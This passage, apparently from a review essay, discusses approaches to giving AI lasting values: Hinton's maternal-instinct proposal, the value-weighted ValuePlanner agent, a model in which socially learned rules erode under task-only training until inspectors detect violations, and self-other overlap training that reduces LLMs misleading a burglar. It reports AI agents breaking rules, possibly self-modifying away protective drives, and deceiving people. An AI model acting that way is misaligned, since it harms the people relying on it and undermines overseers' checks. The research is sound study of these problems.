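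Responses differed over what the comparison implies. LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simpler version of LeCun's own approach. He named submission to humans and empathy as the most important guardrails and compared them to instincts in animals. But Hinton wants to give up submission, since a mother does not obey her baby. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection identifies a real drawback, since a good mother overrules a small child many times a day and most adults would not want an AI to treat them that way. By June 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), Hinton's appeal had started an argument among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of entity or a tool for making predictions.

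Hinton has kept to the idea. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him explaining that he prefers mothers to assistants because "you can't fire your mother". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* covers his spring 2026 talk in Toronto, where he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves and that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

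In October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife, Geoffrey Hinton questioned whether developers could build in a protective drive that would last once an AI could change its own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). That month he and about 400 other scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he told Channel 4 News that people were not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

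Hinton does not specify how to give an AI a maternal instinct. The mouse experiments on parental circuits show that a small group of cells can change how an animal treats its young, but evolution had a long time to make those cells respond to the smells and sounds of pups. No one knows what signals from people should trigger care in an AI. A mother also cares mainly for her own child and may favour that child over everyone else's. An AI that felt this way about its user, or about the company that made it, would care about too few people. Hinton's remark about AIs not wanting to lose the instinct partly addresses the risk that an AI would modify itself to remove it, but the remark applies only to an AI that already has the instinct in the right form.

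### Household agents with built-in values

Two groups have tested simpler versions of built-in or socially learned values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent that lives in a simulated home and receives no instructions. It has bodily states such as tiredness and hunger, and a fixed set of weights for seven values, including security, pleasure, achievement and care for the home. The agent, called ValuePlanner, tries to maximize

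total gain = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ · ΔVᵢ,ₜ

Here ΔVᵢ,ₜ is how much the action at time t advances value i, and wᵢ is how much the agent cares about that value. Suppose playing a game advances pleasure by 5 points and cleaning the kitchen advances care for the home by 4. An agent that weights pleasure at 0.2 and care for the home at 0.8 gets 1 point from the game and 3.2 from cleaning, so it chooses to clean.

A language model generates goals, then critiques and revises them over several rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions. When the researchers gave the agent a high weight for achievement and started it off exhausted, it slept first and worked later. Its fixed weights and changing bodily state combined roughly as Byrnes describes for people.

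The researchers ran ten scenarios, combining five sets of weights with two starting conditions. ValuePlanner's total gain averaged 17.1, compared with 11.9 for D2A, an earlier agent driven by desires such as hunger. It also performed about 16 kinds of action, to D2A's 10. Another language model calculated the gains, and the researchers found that its scores agreed well with the judgments of 13 people.

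Zhang and colleagues state that bodily needs alone are not enough to guide an agent, because they cannot settle a conflict between, say, achievement and pleasure. Their experiment does not test this premise. They gave every agent, including D2A, the same descriptions of the seven values, so no agent was guided by bodily needs alone. ValuePlanner's advantage seems to come mainly from its planning. Without the rounds of self-criticism, it scored 12.4, only slightly more than D2A. ValuePlanner also did not follow its assigned values more faithfully than the other agents, scoring 0.80 on that measure compared with 0.81 for the simplest agent.

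The weights meet the requirement for something that keeps acting while the agent is in use. But because no one else lives in the simulated home, the researchers dropped concern for humanity in general from their starting theory of values and merged kindness with rule-following. The agent's concepts are also fixed, so it cannot discover, for example, that a bowl can serve as a lid. Its values have therefore never been tested against even a small change in its ontology.

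### Learning conduct from people

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, used a mathematical model to study how long an AI keeps to a rule it has learned from people if later training rewards only finishing the task. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and only those that do what the environment rewards are copied again.

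If the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time and good conduct 20 percent, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80 percent of the copies do the task. If every copy always did the task, the population would die out the first time the environment rewarded good conduct. Brennan and colleagues compare this split to spreading money across investments.

An agent that learns by counting its experiences can find the right proportion. Suppose it has met a situation h times among people who always rewarded obeying the rule, and then n times in training that rewarded only the task. If it began with no leaning either way, the share of its copies that break the rule is

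share = (1 + n) ÷ (2 + h + n)

After 100 lessons from people, about 1 percent of the copies break the rule. Twelve rounds of task-only training raise this to 11 percent, and 100 rounds raise it to half. Brennan and colleagues also calculated when an inspector who checks one copy per round would probably have seen a violation.

| Agent's memory | Lessons from people | Task-only rounds until half the copies break the rule | Rounds until the inspector has probably seen a violation |
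|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades by a tenth each round | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades by a tenth each round | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Longer socialization thus delays a general collapse much more than it delays the first violation. Companies also run many copies of a model at once. If the inspector checked 100 copies per round, the first violation after long socialization would appear roughly ten times sooner.

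The agent with the fading memory follows the kind of update rule used earlier for milk, and no amount of teaching protects it for more than seven rounds. It behaves well only as long as it keeps returning to people who reward it. These people play the role that the objection gives to a fixed evaluator in human life. The agent that remembers everything can keep behaving well for a long time without such an evaluator. This supports the rival view that values can settle early and then last, at least when the learner never forgets the experience behind them.

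Brennan and colleagues also considered building the rule in as an absolute prohibition. This protects the rule from later training but also prevents the agent from correcting it through experience. If people reward the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, an agent with the prohibition survives only 20 encounters with the situation on average, while an agent that learns can adapt. LeCun's unchangeable cost module has the same strength and weakness.

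Small neural networks behaved in similar ways. One kind learned to predict whether people would reward the task or good conduct. When it kept training on its whole history, it broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 rounds of task-only training per situation. The rate was more than 97 percent after three or four rounds when it trained only on the latest example.

Another kind of network learned to repeat whatever had earned it a reward. When it could practise on its whole history, it never broke the rule in familiar situations, even during task-only training. But when the researchers raised the value of the task to twice the highest value it had met, it broke the rule 69 percent of the time. Its behaviour in familiar situations was therefore weak evidence of what it would do when the task was worth more.

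These networks are tiny, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way. Their theory also assumes that the agent can always tell which situation it is in and that its objectives stay fixed. They note that an agent may fail to recognize that a new situation calls for a rule it already knows. A change in the agent's concepts would cause this failure, and the theory does not settle what would then happen to the agent's learned conduct.

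### Self-other overlap

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried to make language models more considerate without giving them any new source of reward. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, started from the finding that some of the same brain areas are active when people feel something themselves and when they see others feel it. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or about someone else, and trained the model to process both in the same way:

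loss = average of (activation for self − activation for other)²

The activations are the numbers that a chosen layer of the network produces for each prompt. A smaller loss means the model represents itself and the other person more similarly.

The researchers tested the models on a story in which a burglar asks which room to search and the model knows which one contains the valuable object. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters misled the burglar 73.6 percent of the time before the training and 17.2 percent afterwards. The rate fell from 100 to 9.3 percent in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and from 100 to 2.7 percent in a model with 78 billion.

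These effects are large, but they may not reflect concern for anyone. If the model no longer distinguishes well between where it would look and where it should send the burglar, it will name the right room in both cases. Most people would also think it acceptable to mislead a burglar, so the test does not show whether a model that names the right room is honest or confused.

The training changes how the model represents people, but nothing preserves the change after training ends. The resemblance may fade because a learner soon notices which of two similar thoughts brings the reward or penalty, which is also why Byrnes proposed pausing learning when nobody is present. For example, an animal penalized only for seeing a spider will learn to feel better as soon as it closes its eyes. Similarly, a model later rewarded for treating its own interests differently from other people's could learn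 to separate them again.

Self-other overlap therefore provides part of a connection between concepts of other people and an evaluator, but not the evaluator itself. It might do more in an AI that had something like pain of its own, because the overlap could then make another person's pain unpleasant to the AI too.
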